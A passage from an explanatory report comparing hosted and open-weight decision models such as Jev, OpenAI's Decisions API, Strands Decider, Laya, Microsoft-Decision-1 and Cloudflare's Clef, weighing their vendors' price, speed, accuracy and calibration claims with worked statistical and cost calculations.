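Luna's results in TypeSafe's September test also don't apply to the Decisions API. TypeSafe published them before GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September, so they must be from an earlier Luna.

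### What five customers reported

For the general release, OpenAI published statements from five companies that had tried the API. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* reproduces them.

| Company | Task | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, document storage | Routing certificates of insurance | About 5× faster, same accuracy | The Responses API |
| Datadog, software monitoring | Rating the risk of an AI agent's commands | 40× faster at p95, comparable accuracy | "Available frontier models" |
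| Ramp, company spending | Matching AI costs to the work they paid for | 4× faster, 30% cheaper, no loss of accuracy | GPT-6 Luna |
| Sierra, customer-service agents | Not specified | p95 under 280 ms, about 3× faster, 90% cheaper per call, no drop in customer outcomes | Its previous approach |
| Speak, language learning | Choosing the next action in a lesson | 0.13 s instead of 1.4 s | Its time to next action without the integration |

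None of the five compares the Decisions API with Jev. They show what a company can gain by moving from a language model to the API, but moving to Jev might bring as much or more. OpenAI also chose which customers to quote and had no reason to quote a disappointed one.

The size of each gain depends heavily on what the service was compared with. Box and Ramp compared it with the nearest alternative, OpenAI's own text interface or Luna itself, and found it five and four times as fast, respectively. These figures are the best guide for a developer who already uses a small model, and they are about half of the advertised maximum. Datadog's 40-fold gain is relative to frontier models, the largest and most capable models, which are usually slow. Switching to any small model would have produced some of that gain.

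The savings differ for the same reason. Luna's input costs the same in both interfaces, so a company that switches from Luna to the Decisions API saves only the charge for output, which costs five times as much per token as input. Ramp's 30% saving would fit if Luna had been producing about 86 tokens for every 1,000 it read. For Sierra to save 90% this way, its old model would have had to produce nearly twice as many tokens as it read, which is unlikely for short decisions. Sierra had probably been using a more expensive model, and if so, much of its saving came from replacing that model.

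Datadog's use is the most demanding of the five. Its AI agent repairs faults without human help by writing shell commands, which are direct instructions to a computer's operating system. The Decisions API rates how risky each command is before it runs. Every command has to wait for this check, so the slowest responses matter as much as the typical one, and p95 is the right measure.

"Comparable accuracy" is harder to interpret in Datadog's case. If 2 commands in 100 are dangerous, a system that approves everything is 98% accurate. Someone deciding whether to trust such a check would want to know how many dangerous commands it let through and how many harmless ones it stopped, but Datadog's published statement gives neither number.

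Speak's delay fell from 1.4 seconds, which is a noticeable pause in a conversation, to 0.13 seconds, which hardly is. But Speak measured the whole path from speech to action, using the link to GPT-Live, so part of the gain may come from starting while the learner is still talking rather than from a faster decision.

### How much 30 documents can show

Of the five, only Box gives the size of its test. It used 30 certificates of insurance (documents that prove a company is insured), which is a very small sample for a claim about accuracy.

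Take the best possible case, in which the API routed all 30 correctly. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. With an error rate of 5%, the chance would be 21%. A perfect result would therefore be surprising if the API got one document in ten wrong, but not if it got one in twenty wrong. By the usual 95% standard, the highest error rate e that fits a perfect result is the solution of

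(1 − e)³⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 9.5%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 certificates would send 950 of them to the wrong place. To show that the error rate is below 1%, Box would need about 300 documents without a single mistake.

Box reported that the Decisions API was as accurate as the Responses API, but both may have made mistakes. If each got 27 of the 30 documents right, the true accuracy of each could be from about 73% to 98%. The two could also tie on so few documents even if one is more accurate. If the Responses API never made a mistake on such certificates and the Decisions API made one in every 20, they would still tie in about a fifth of tests of this size.

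The test can't show much about the probabilities either, although Box relies on them to send uncertain cases to human reviewers. With 30 documents, each of the ten groups that Rafe and Das use to measure calibration would contain only three. Box's finding on speed is much more reliable, because 30 timings are enough to detect a fivefold difference in typical response time. They are too few to measure the slowest 5%, which would be only one or two documents.

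Thirty documents was a sensible size for Box's first trial, but a company that plans to route insurance documents automatically shouldn't treat the result as evidence that doing so is safe.

### Was it a move against Jev?

Much of the press treated the Decisions API as an attack on TypeSafe's Jev. The title of 杨's report on the preview describes OpenAI as competing head-on with Jev. Three weeks later, Webrazzi's headline, *OpenAI, Jev'e rakip hızlı karar alma aracı Decisions API'ı genel kullanıma açtı* (2026), called the API a rival to Jev. Willison described it as "Jev-style". All three are right that the products compete, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI built its service because of Jev or meant to hurt TypeSafe.

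OpenAI said it built the API because applications and agents constantly make small decisions, such as where to route a request or which action to take next. Each is simple, but together they cost time and money. This is a believable reason to build the product, but it doesn't explain the timing, because developers had been paying for slow, wordy classifications for years.

The timing suggests that Jev prompted OpenAI's preview, which came 14 days after TypeSafe's launch and 11 days after Vercel reported Jev's record adoption. Two weeks is very little time to build a new model but enough to prepare an interface to an existing one. OpenAI also announced the service a week before developers could use it, as a company might if it had started late and wanted to present the service on time.

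The same dates also have innocent explanations. OpenAI would be expected to present new developer tools at DevDay with or without a competitor. GPT-6 Luna came out only on 22 September, so a service built on it could hardly have appeared much earlier. The dates also don't show when work on the service began.

The two products are also very similar. Both have the same three types of question and charge for input but not output. Willison already had a small program for using Jev from the command line. He asked another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to read the new documentation and write an equivalent for the Decisions API, which he released the day the beta opened. It is fair to suspect that OpenAI's engineers had looked closely at Jev.

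But a team that had never heard of Jev might have come up with much the same design. The three question types match the long-standing statistical division of outcomes into yes or no, unordered categories and ordered levels. Not charging for output is a natural choice when the model writes no text. The similarity would be better evidence of copying if it included details that TypeSafe had chosen arbitrarily.

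OpenAI had also been moving in this direction before September. In June it began to return moderation scores, which rate text for harmful content, alongside generated answers. In July it cut the price of the previous Luna by 80%, which made the model more attractive for large numbers of small tasks. OpenAI's own agents also need quick judgments. Since 30 October, it has let developers use a model to approve or refuse an agent's requests to use tools, based on how risky the requests are. These products gave OpenAI reasons to want a decision service regardless of what TypeSafe did.

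Jev probably still influenced OpenAI, at least in the timing of its launch and how it presented the product. OpenAI launched soon after Jev, demand for Jev was public, and the two interfaces are similar. The claim that OpenAI set out to damage TypeSafe is much harder to support. OpenAI charges more than twice Jev's price per input token, which is an odd choice for a company trying to drive a cheaper competitor out of the market. Its published customer results compare the service with language models, and the link to GPT-Live makes the service more useful to existing OpenAI customers.

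By the end of September, Jev was ahead in attention and first-time users, but nobody had shown that it was ahead in regular use, so OpenAI may not have been catching up with a clear leader.

OpenAI could still take business from TypeSafe without intending to harm it. Ramp compared the Decisions API with GPT-6 Luna, and Box compared it with the Responses API, so both had at least tested OpenAI's models on these tasks. For such companies, the Decisions API is another interface from a supplier they know. To use Jev, they would have to assess a new company, agree terms with it or a reseller, and send it their customers' data.

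## Strands Decider 2B and other models developers can run themselves

A company that doesn't want to send its customers' data to TypeSafe or OpenAI can run a decision model on its own computers if the model has open weights, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released such a model, Strands Decider 2B, on 1 October 2026, two days after OpenAI previewed the Decisions API.

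Strands Decider 2B began when Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, saw Jev and tried to build his own version, according to *Amazon випускає власний клон Jev, оскільки моделі прийняття рішень заполонили мережу* (Сизов, 2026). His prototype briefly led its size class on JevBench, a public ranking of decision models, and other Amazon engineers then refined it for release. Brooker said AWS customers often needed software to choose the next step in a workflow, which doesn't always require a full language model. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026) describes the released model as small, open-source and meant for experiments and local development.

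### Turning a language model into a decision model

The technical details come from DoNews' *亚马逊开源Strands Decider 2B决策模型* (2026), a short news item that the site labels as machine-written. Amazon built Strands Decider 2B from Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with about 2 billion parameters. It replaced the last part of the model, which scores every token the model could write next, with a "pointer head" of about 1.04 million parameters that scores the developer's options instead.

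Amazon also adjusted the rest of the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of further training that uses fewer computing resources than ordinary training. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table as it is and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. For a table with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, ordinary training would change 4 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting Amazon used, the thin tables are 2,000 by 16 and 16 by 2,000, so training changes 64,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

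The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is a formula called the softmax. If option i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

*Jev in 25 lines of Python* (O.Carmo, 2026) shows this step with a small open language model and an email that asks for a password on a sign-in page outside the company. The model scores "legitimate" at 26.254, "spam" at 27.262 and "phishing" at 29.614. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. Phishing scores 2.352 points higher than spam, so it is exp(2.352), or about 10.5, times as probable. The probabilities are 0.031 for legitimate, 0.084 for spam and 0.885 for phishing.

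O.Carmo's script needs no training because it reads the scores the language model gives to the letters A, B and C, as OpenAI may do with Luna. But Tahir (2026) warns in *Build your own decision model* that, without further training, such scores shouldn't be treated as the probability that an answer is right. A developer can therefore copy Jev's output format in an afternoon, but getting useful probabilities takes more work.

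According to *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (Faisal, 2026), the first Strands Decider scored each option independently. This makes it harder to score an option like "something else", which depends on what the other options are, and it can also repeat work. *BranchOne* (Demir, 2026) describes a small model of the same name, built along similar lines, in which every option gets its own copy of the message and the question. If the message and question total 300 tokens and there are four options of 20 tokens each, the model processes 1,280 tokens instead of 380, unless the software stores and reuses the shared part.

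### Speed, accuracy and Amazon's own use

Strands Decider 2B runs on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, or more slowly on an ordinary processor. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 4 GB, so they fit on many laptops. DoNews reports a median response time of 153 milliseconds for small decisions on an RTX 3090, a 2020 Nvidia gaming card, which is close to the 150 milliseconds OpenAI announced for its own service. A company that runs the model on site also avoids the delay of sending requests over the internet.

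DoNews reports that Strands Decider 2B came third on JevBench for accuracy and calibration among models of about its size. That ranking leaves out larger models and those of unknown size, so it isn't enough for a developer to decide between Strands Decider 2B and Jev. The prototype briefly ranked first, but that result doesn't apply to the model Amazon released.

*AWS debuts Strands Decider 2B, a first lightweight decision model* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the AWS team criticised Jev at the launch because they thought its parallel answers caused problems with complex tasks. But Strands Decider, like Jev, doesn't write out intermediate steps, so it probably has trouble with many of the same tasks.

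The best evidence that the model is useful comes from inside Amazon. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two engineers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, in one of Amazon's largest internal ticketing systems. Faisal adds that Strands Decider labels tickets there, and that the change cut labelling costs by 98% and made each call 78% faster. These figures come from real work at a large scale rather than a launch-day benchmark, but neither measures whether the labels are right.

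In another Amazon test, Decider sent each task to either the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 or the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. This cost 44% as much as using Sonnet for everything and solved 94% as many tasks, so each solved task cost a little under half as much. Judging how much Decider's choices contributed would also require results from random routing, which would look good too if Haiku can solve most of the tasks.

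Amazon released a second version on 23 November, with five models based on Google's Gemma 4. The smallest can run on an ordinary processor and the largest has 31 billion parameters. The models process the whole input in both directions before scoring the options, so a detail at the end of a message can change how they interpret the beginning. Amazon trained them on 17.48 million example decisions and published the weights, data and training scripts. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models.

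The largest new model averaged 82.1 on six public text benchmarks, up from 70.0 for the largest first-generation model. Faisal cautions that Amazon ran these tests itself and that the two models differ in size. *亚马逊发布 5 款决策模型，基于谷歌 Gemma 4 打造* (杨, 2026) identifies the older model as "26B-A4B", which normally means it has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. The new model uses far more computation per token, so some of the 12-point gain may come from that rather than the new design or data.

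### Copies of Jev within days

Independent developers released their own decision models before Amazon did. Jared Palmer, an engineering executive at the AI company Cognition, started Kev two days after Jev's launch and released a first model that evening. *Kev-9B* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written by a language model, describes that first model as a pointer head and a rank-16 LoRA on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Amazon later used much the same design.

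By 20 September there were three larger versions, with up to 9 billion parameters. An automated research process had trained them overnight for about $475. It ran eight trials under a budget and a stopping rule that Palmer's project had set in advance. The largest version fits on a Mac with 32 GB of memory.

Kev accepts requests in the same format as Jev, so a developer can point TypeSafe's own Python library at a local copy of Kev. Kev's answers are not as good as Jev's. On general knowledge questions, Kev-9B scored 74% and Jev scored 90%. The overall gap is less clear, because Hermes puts it at 4.5 percentage points but quotes scores of 83.7% and 85.7%, which are two points apart. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows what data Jev was trained on, so its training data may have included some of the test questions.

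Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer, soon added decision models in version 0.35. *A model that cannot say the wrong word* (Gubsky, 2026) reports that Ollama offered four in early October: nimble, clef, clef-flash and tev1. By late October, k33g could use the same type of request with Ollama and two similar programs, llama.cpp and llmman, as described in *One day, one feature* (2026). His example used d1-3B, a model from Liquid AI, to choose a spell for a wizard in a fantasy game.

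Gubsky tested Nimble in his software, which searches a store of documents and ranks the results by relevance. A language model had been writing out the ranking, and it sometimes included a passage that wasn't on the list or added a comment that the program couldn't read. After he switched to Nimble, the share of relevant passages that ranked in the top five rose from 58.8% to 74.0% on a public test, and ranking took about a third of the time.

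Gubsky also found that Nimble's probabilities are useful for comparing options within one answer, but that 0.8 in one request doesn't necessarily mean the same as 0.8 in another. They are good enough to sort search results, but setting a fixed threshold would require further tests.

Before OpenAI previewed the Decisions API, TypeSafe already had competition from Kev and Laya, two free models that developers could use without per-request fees.

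### Laya and the argument over who was first

Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, who runs ConvAI Innovations, published Laya on 18 September, three days after Jev's launch. In *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago* (Mukkunnoth, 2026), he accuses TypeSafe of presenting as a breakthrough a concept he had published in 2025. The announcement drew about 300 comments on Hacker News, and *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model* (Maier, 2026) notes that most of them were about who had the idea first. The press took up a stronger version of the claim. The headline of *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* (Ferreira, 2026) refers to a researcher's claim that TypeSafe copied the research.

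Mukkunnoth's evidence is a series of dated publications. In March 2025 he released a paper, a model and a dataset for predicting whether a sales conversation would end in a purchase. The model used reinforcement learning, as Jev does, and returned a probability after each turn without writing text. In September 2025 he published a second paper, on decisions that fit a predefined format. So he had publicly described important parts of the idea a year before Jev came out.

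But the sales model answered one question about one type of conversation, while Jev works with any question and any list of answers. Mukkunnoth acknowledges this difference when he writes that Jev "generalized" the approach. The system in the second paper sounds closer to Jev, but having the same goal doesn't mean the two work the same way.

The basic idea is also much older than either. Maier points out that a model that reads text and returns a probability for each category is a classifier. Rewarding a forecaster for honest probabilities goes back to work by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. This history weakens both TypeSafe's claim to a breakthrough and Mukkunnoth's claim to have been first.

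There is no good public evidence that TypeSafe copied him. The company dates from 2024, before his first paper, but that doesn't show when it settled on Jev's design. Outsiders still can't compare that design with his. The idea is so general that two teams could easily have arrived at it separately.

The evidence that Laya borrowed from Jev is much clearer. Laya uses the same three types of question, including TypeSafe's odd word "noul", and the same name for its training method. In *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya*, Dubois (2026) added both models to a customer-service program and found that they accept almost the same requests. Mukkunnoth deserves credit for publishing related work early, but the product he released in September 2026 was a response to Jev.

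Unlike the models based on Qwen, Laya uses an encoder, a network that reads text in both directions and isn't designed to generate it. The software inserts a special marker for each option, and the model calculates a score at each marker. The main English version has 421 million parameters, about a fifth as many as Strands Decider 2B. ConvAI Innovations' *laya* offers it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

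Mukkunnoth's own tests show that the English version can be highly confident in wrong answers in some languages. He tested it on texts in 51 languages, with 20 possible answers for each text. In Khmer it got none of 100 questions right, but its average confidence was 95%. In Hebrew it got 6% right, with an average confidence of 96%. A company that sent uncertain cases to a person would have sent almost none of these, because the model's confidence was high for nearly every wrong answer. Laya now checks which alphabet a text uses and picks the English or the multilingual version before it makes a decision.

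### What a company gains and takes on

A company that runs its own model doesn't have to send customer data to another firm, which can matter more than price to a hospital or a bank. The model also stays the same until the company replaces it, so a threshold that staff tested in October still applies to the same model in March. The vendor of a hosted service can change the model, as OpenAI did when it fixed how GPT-6 Luna processed images.

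The company can also train the model further on its own labelled examples, which TypeSafe doesn't allow with Jev. A business with thousands of old tickets could use an open decision model immediately and train it on those tickets later. If training adds anything like the 13 percentage points that labels added in Rafe and Das's banking test, the gain would outweigh the small differences between most decision models.

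In return, the company has to provide enough hardware for its busiest hour and have someone to repair the system when it fails. A hosted service charges only for the requests a customer sends, but a rented GPU costs the same per hour whether or not it is handling requests.

### When running a model is cheaper than Jev

Whether this saves money depends mainly on how busy the hardware is. Suppose a server with one Tesla T4, an older and fairly cheap GPU, rents for $0.50 an hour. Maier reports measured speeds for Laya's English version on a T4 of 39.5 milliseconds for a single question, and 103 to 332 questions a second when the card processes many at once.

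For comparison, Jev would charge $8.82 for a million requests like Copes's sponsorship enquiry, which contains three questions. That is $2.94 per million questions.

| Setup | Questions per second | Cost per million questions at full load | Load needed to match Jev's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, one question at a time | 25 | $5.49 | Never matches it |
| Laya, many at once, lower speed | 103 | $1.35 | 46% |
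| Laya, many at once, higher speed | 332 | $0.42 | 14% |
| Jev | | $2.94 | |

The server costs $12 a day, and $12 buys about 1.36 million of these requests from Jev. A company with fewer requests than that should use Jev if price is all that matters. For any other server or service, the break-even number of requests per hour is

hourly cost of the server ÷ hosted price per request.

OpenAI charges more than twice as much per input token as TypeSafe, so the server would become cheaper than the Decisions API at some volume below 680,000 requests a day, not counting any discount for repeated input.

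The calculation assumes that requests arrive evenly. If all 1.36 million came within eight working hours, the server would have to answer 142 questions a second, which one card couldn't do at the lower speed. The calculation also leaves out staff costs. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends five hours a month on the system, that adds $500 to a monthly server bill of about $365 and raises the break-even point to about 3.2 million requests a day.

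Even well above that point, the savings are small. A company with 10 million such requests a day would pay TypeSafe about $88 a day, so self-hosting could save it at most that much. Few companies would switch from Jev to a self-hosted model to save money. A company has a better reason to switch if it needs to keep data in house, hold the version fixed or train the model on its own examples.

Running a small model is easier to justify for a company that still uses a large language model. In TypeSafe's workflow test, Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $0.117 per case, so the $12-a-day server would pay for itself at about 100 cases a day, if the small model is good enough for the job. This is why Amazon could cut its labelling costs by 98%. Most of that saving came from giving up the large model, so a cheap hosted decision model would probably have achieved much of it too.

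## Hosted rivals from Microsoft, Cloudflare and others

Jev also competes with other hosted decision models priced by the token. Cloudflare, whose worldwide network delivers and protects websites, launched two such models on 1 October 2026, the day Amazon released Strands Decider 2B. Microsoft followed on 9 October. Both companies adopted Jev's request format, so developers can switch from Jev to either with few changes to their code.

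### Microsoft-Decision-1

Microsoft sells Microsoft-Decision-1 through Foundry, its cloud service for building AI applications, and through the reseller OpenRouter. According to the launch post, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026), Microsoft further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, to score a fixed set of answers in a single pass. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft has not published its model's weights.

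PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), a Korean forum post based on Microsoft's documentation, reports that Microsoft-Decision-1 accepts text or JSON, but not images. An input can hold up to 32,768 tokens, about what Jev allows for a state and one question. The three question types have the same names as Jev's, including "noul", and return the same kinds of probabilities. Microsoft recommends using scores to rank cases or set thresholds, not as absolute grades.

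To switch from Jev to Microsoft's service, a developer changes the web address, the access credentials and the model name in the request. Handling the reply takes more care, because Microsoft's documentation does not mention the separate confidence figure that Jev returns. If a program sends a ticket to a person whenever Jev's confidence is below 0.6, the developer may have to use the top probability instead and find a new threshold for it.

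Microsoft trained the model on public datasets and synthetic examples it made, and used no customer data. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, warns that decision models can inherit the mistakes of larger models used to train them. That risk applies here if a larger model supplied the answers to Microsoft's synthetic examples.

The price is $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, the same as Jev's. A company choosing between the two therefore has to compare quality, speed and convenience.

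### Microsoft's comparison with Jev

Microsoft tested Microsoft-Decision-1 on 36 public and private benchmarks containing 147,137 questions, none of which it had used in training. PyTorchKR reports that the model had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, at 83.5%, while Jev 1.13.0 scored 82.3%. The comparison also covered OpenAI's Decisions API and five open models, including Strands Decider 2B. Microsoft first published its results without Jev, then added it to the accuracy and calibration comparisons.

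With so many questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The choice of benchmarks matters more. If each benchmark counts equally, an average lead of 1.2 points over 36 benchmarks is a total lead of about 43 points, so replacing one benchmark that Microsoft won by 25 points with one it lost by 20 would put Jev ahead. Microsoft chose the benchmarks, and outsiders can't rerun the private ones. JevBench, which Microsoft doesn't control, ranked the model below both Jev and the Decisions API a day after the launch.

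Microsoft-Decision-1 came third for calibration in Microsoft's own test, with a score of 92.2. Microsoft advertises the model's probabilities as "calibrated", but this result gives developers no reason to trust them without testing.

Srivastava describes Microsoft-Decision-1 as 4.5 times quicker than Quyet-1.0-Large, an open decision model, and 35 times quicker than GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Smith, writing four days later, gives the same figure for Sol but names a different runner-up, H2O-Lightning-4B, and says Microsoft's model was 2.5 times quicker. Neither article gives a speed ratio between Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev.

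### Clef and Clef-flash

Cloudflare offers Clef and Clef-flash on Workers AI, its service for running AI models on its own network. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) presents them as open models for fast classification and for AI agents. Clef, with 27 billion parameters, is meant for the most precise decisions, and Clef-flash, with 9 billion, for the fastest. Cloudflare describes Clef as a further-trained version of Qwen 3.8 and publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence, so customers can also run it themselves.

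Both models accept text and up to four images, and answer up to 64 questions per request. They return the same three kinds of answer as Jev, including the confidence figure for a choice. Cloudflare also launched a service, initially for selected partners, that uses reinforcement learning to train the models further on a customer's data. TypeSafe doesn't offer this for Jev.

The results below come from Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper* and its earlier launch entry. Higher numbers are better, except for the times.

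| Test | Clef | Clef-flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools correctly | 98.47 | 98.76 | 95.75 |
| Banking queries, 77 categories | 94.20 | 90.93 | 79.74 |
| Virtual-assistant requests, 150 categories or none | 97.43 | 66.77 | 89.27 |
| Home appliances | 82.95 | 97.73 | 52.27 |
| Median response time | 209 ms | 39 ms | 524 ms |
| p95 response time | 239 ms | 122 ms | 536 ms |

Cloudflare reports that "a Clef model" scored highest on 7 of 10 benchmarks. That count combines the best results of two models, Clef and Clef-flash, but each request goes to only one of them. Clef-flash scored 22 points lower than Jev on the virtual-assistant requests, and Clef scored 15 points lower than Clef-flash on home appliances. A developer who picks Clef-flash for its speed can't assume it will match Clef's accuracy.

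The home-appliance test also looks small, since all three scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 88 (73, 86 and 46). Jev's deficit is too large to be chance even with 88 cases, but a test this small covers only a narrow range of tasks.

The banking result needs a different kind of caution. The measure is macro-F1, which starts with two figures for each category. Precision, P, is the share of queries put in the category that belong there, and recall, R, is the share of the category's queries that the model found. The category's score is

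F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average over all 77 categories, each with equal weight. Clef's lead over Jev is about 14 points. In Rafe and Das's test on similar queries, a classifier trained on labelled examples beat Jev by 13 points in plain accuracy. One possible explanation for Clef's score is that its training included labelled banking queries of this kind. If so, a shop or a hospital with its own categories should expect a smaller gain.

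Clef also beat Jev in three of the four office workflows that TypeSafe wrote for its own launch: invoice processing, customer service and security incidents. This is more persuasive than a win on tests that Cloudflare picked, because TypeSafe chose the tasks. But the reference answers came from other AI models, so the result shows that Clef agreed with those models more often than Jev did.

Clef costs $0.240 per million input tokens, nearly six times as much as Jev. Clef-flash initially cost $0.090. Cloudflare later cut that to $0.038, slightly below Jev's price, but also reduced the maximum input from 64,000 tokens to 24,000. According to Cloudflare, 0.24% of requests were longer than that. A customer who regularly sends long contracts could exceed the new limit, and would then have to pay more than six times as much for Clef or run Clef-flash on their own hardware.

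### What a nearby server saves

An application that calls a hosted model waits mainly for data to travel to the server and back and for the model to run. Cloudflare advertises that it shortens the travel time by running Clef on GPUs across its network, close to users.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so every 100 km between the application and the model adds at least 1 ms to the round trip. Frankfurt is about 9,100 km from San Francisco, so the minimum round trip is about 91 ms. Real connections take longer because cables don't follow the shortest route and network equipment adds delays. For example, a round trip might take 150 ms to a distant server and 10 ms to a nearby one.

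| Model's own time | Total, distant server | Total, nearby server | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 190 ms | 50 ms | 74% |
| 100 ms | 250 ms | 110 ms | 56% |
| 200 ms | 350 ms | 210 ms | 40% |
| 500 ms | 650 ms | 510 ms | 22% |

The nearby server always saves 140 ms, which is over half of the total wait if the model needs 100 ms but only about a fifth if it needs 500 ms, so distance matters more as models get faster. A company in San Francisco that already uses a server in the same region would save almost nothing.

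The delay adds up when each decision depends on the one before. Smith repeats Microsoft's example of an agent that makes 20 decisions in a row, where an extra 100 ms per decision adds two seconds. The 140 ms above would add 2.8 seconds. If the 20 questions are independent, the developer can send them all in one request. With the distant server, that avoids 19 trips of 150 ms, or 2.85 seconds, slightly more than moving the server would save.

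Network delay depends on how far the model is from the software that calls it, and that software may not be near the user. If a shop in Madrid runs its website on a server in Virginia, moving the model to Madrid would make each decision slower, because the request would have to cross the Atlantic and back. Cloudflare's approach works best for customers who also run their application code on its network. Even then, looking up an order in a distant database could take longer than the decision.

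Long inputs can also add more delay than the network. After Cloudflare improved its software, Clef's median time was 152 ms for about 800 tokens, 305 ms for 3,400 and 1,635 ms for 16,000. Cutting a 16,000-token support history to the relevant 3,400 tokens would save 1.3 seconds, about nine times the 140 ms saved by using the nearby server. In another Cloudflare test, fetching, rendering and classifying a website took 2.2 seconds with Clef and 4.7 seconds with the language model gpt-oss-120b. Loading the page probably took most of the 2.2 seconds, so saving 140 ms would make little difference.

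Network delay may also exaggerate Clef's advantage in Cloudflare's claim that it is 2.5 times as fast as Jev. TypeSafe doesn't publish Jev's weights, so Cloudflare could only test Jev on somebody else's servers, and the 524 ms it measured presumably includes network time. If the network took 100 ms, Jev itself needed about 424 ms. Clef would then be only about twice as fast, assuming Cloudflare's times for its own models included no network delay, and Clef-flash would still be about 11 times as fast.

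### Solar Decide and later entrants

Upstage, a South Korean AI company, released Solar Decide in September 2026, the same month as Jev, according to LLM Reference's *Upstage*. Liquid AI offered a hosted model called d1 that accepts Jev's requests, then released d1-3B for developers to run themselves. Perplexity, the AI search company, also entered the market with Perplexity Decider. By 18 October, Zinner's *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (2026) had compared it with Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and both Clef models on a newsletter's queue of incoming stories.

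Microsoft replaced its decision model's base model within six weeks. At the October launch, it planned to rebuild the decision model on its own language models and OpenAI's, but Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 18 November, uses Google's Gemma 4. The company reports that the new version is more than twice as fast and better calibrated, and it accepts images. The speedup probably comes partly from new software for running the model and partly from Gemma's larger network, which uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

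The new version averaged 78.8% on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, and led in seven of nine task categories. The first version scored 83.5% on a different set of tests, so the lower score isn't evidence that the model got worse. A company that upgrades should still recheck its thresholds.

Cloudflare later added Clef-omni, which also accepts sound and video and costs $0.150 per million input tokens. In Cloudflare's example, a technician sends a photo of a machine, a recording of it running and a video of its fan. The model checks whether the serial number is visible, whether the machine sounds normal and whether the fan is turning. A text-only model would need another model to describe the recordings first, and a speech transcript would miss a rattle. Cloudflare gives response times of about 20 ms for text and 300 ms for a 21-second video with sound. On a phishing test, Clef-omni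 scored 73.2%, lower than Clef's 79.6%.

### Cloud platforms, networks and marketplaces

Microsoft sells its decision model through its cloud platform, Foundry. Existing Foundry customers can add the model to their accounts and choose where their data is processed. Version 1.1 costs $0.042 per million tokens without a regional restriction, $0.046 in the US and $0.050 in the EU or the Asia-Pacific region. For a million requests of 210 tokens each, processing in the EU costs $1.68 more than processing without a regional restriction.

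Microsoft also puts the model inside other products. *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a preview of three ready-made steps, Yes/No, Choice and Score, that customers can add to automated business processes without setting up a model. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) describes using the model to check whether an AI agent followed a policy or completed its task. A developer who already uses the model to make the agent's decisions should pick a different judge, since the same model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

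Foundry customers can also buy OpenAI's service there (Microsoft, *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API*, 2026). Microsoft therefore competes with OpenAI for these requests but keeps the customer whichever service they choose.

Cloudflare's main product is its network. Anyone can download Clef for free, so Cloudflare earns money from it by running it for customers and helping them train it. Customers can spend the same prepaid credits on Clef and other companies' models, and can connect Clef's decisions to the websites and programs they already run with Cloudflare.

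Marketplaces such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway let a small company reach developers quickly, as Vercel did for Jev, but they make it just as easy for developers to try a competitor. Vercel now also sells Microsoft-Decision-1.1. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, used OpenRouter to put the same question about rain to several types of model.

TypeSafe uses these marketplaces too, but Jev is its main product, and the company has no cloud platform or network to support it. At $0.042 per million input tokens, TypeSafe needs about 24 trillion input tokens to bring in $1 million, before any reseller's share. At 210 tokens per request, that is about 310 million requests a day for a year. Microsoft and Cloudflare can afford to earn very little from decisions if the feature helps them keep customers who pay for other services, but TypeSafe has to make its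 money from decisions unless it finds something else to sell.

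## How the products compare on price, speed and accuracy

Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and their main rivals take similar requests and return the same kinds of answer, but they differ in the input they accept, in price and in where they run. The table gives the terms their makers published between September and November 2026.

| Product | Input | Limit per request | Price per million input tokens | Reported response time | Weights | Where it runs |
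|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Text, JSON; images only to locate objects | 64,000 tokens | $0.042 | 70–500 ms | Closed | TypeSafe's servers, through resellers too |
| Decisions API | Text, images, JSON | 400 questions | $0.10, or $0.01 if cached | About 150 ms | Closed | OpenAI's servers, Microsoft Foundry |
| Strands Decider 2B | Text | | No fee | 153 ms median on an RTX 3090 | Open | The user's own computer |
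| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Text, JSON | 32,768 tokens | $0.042 | 35× faster than GPT-6 Sol | Closed | Microsoft Foundry, OpenRouter |
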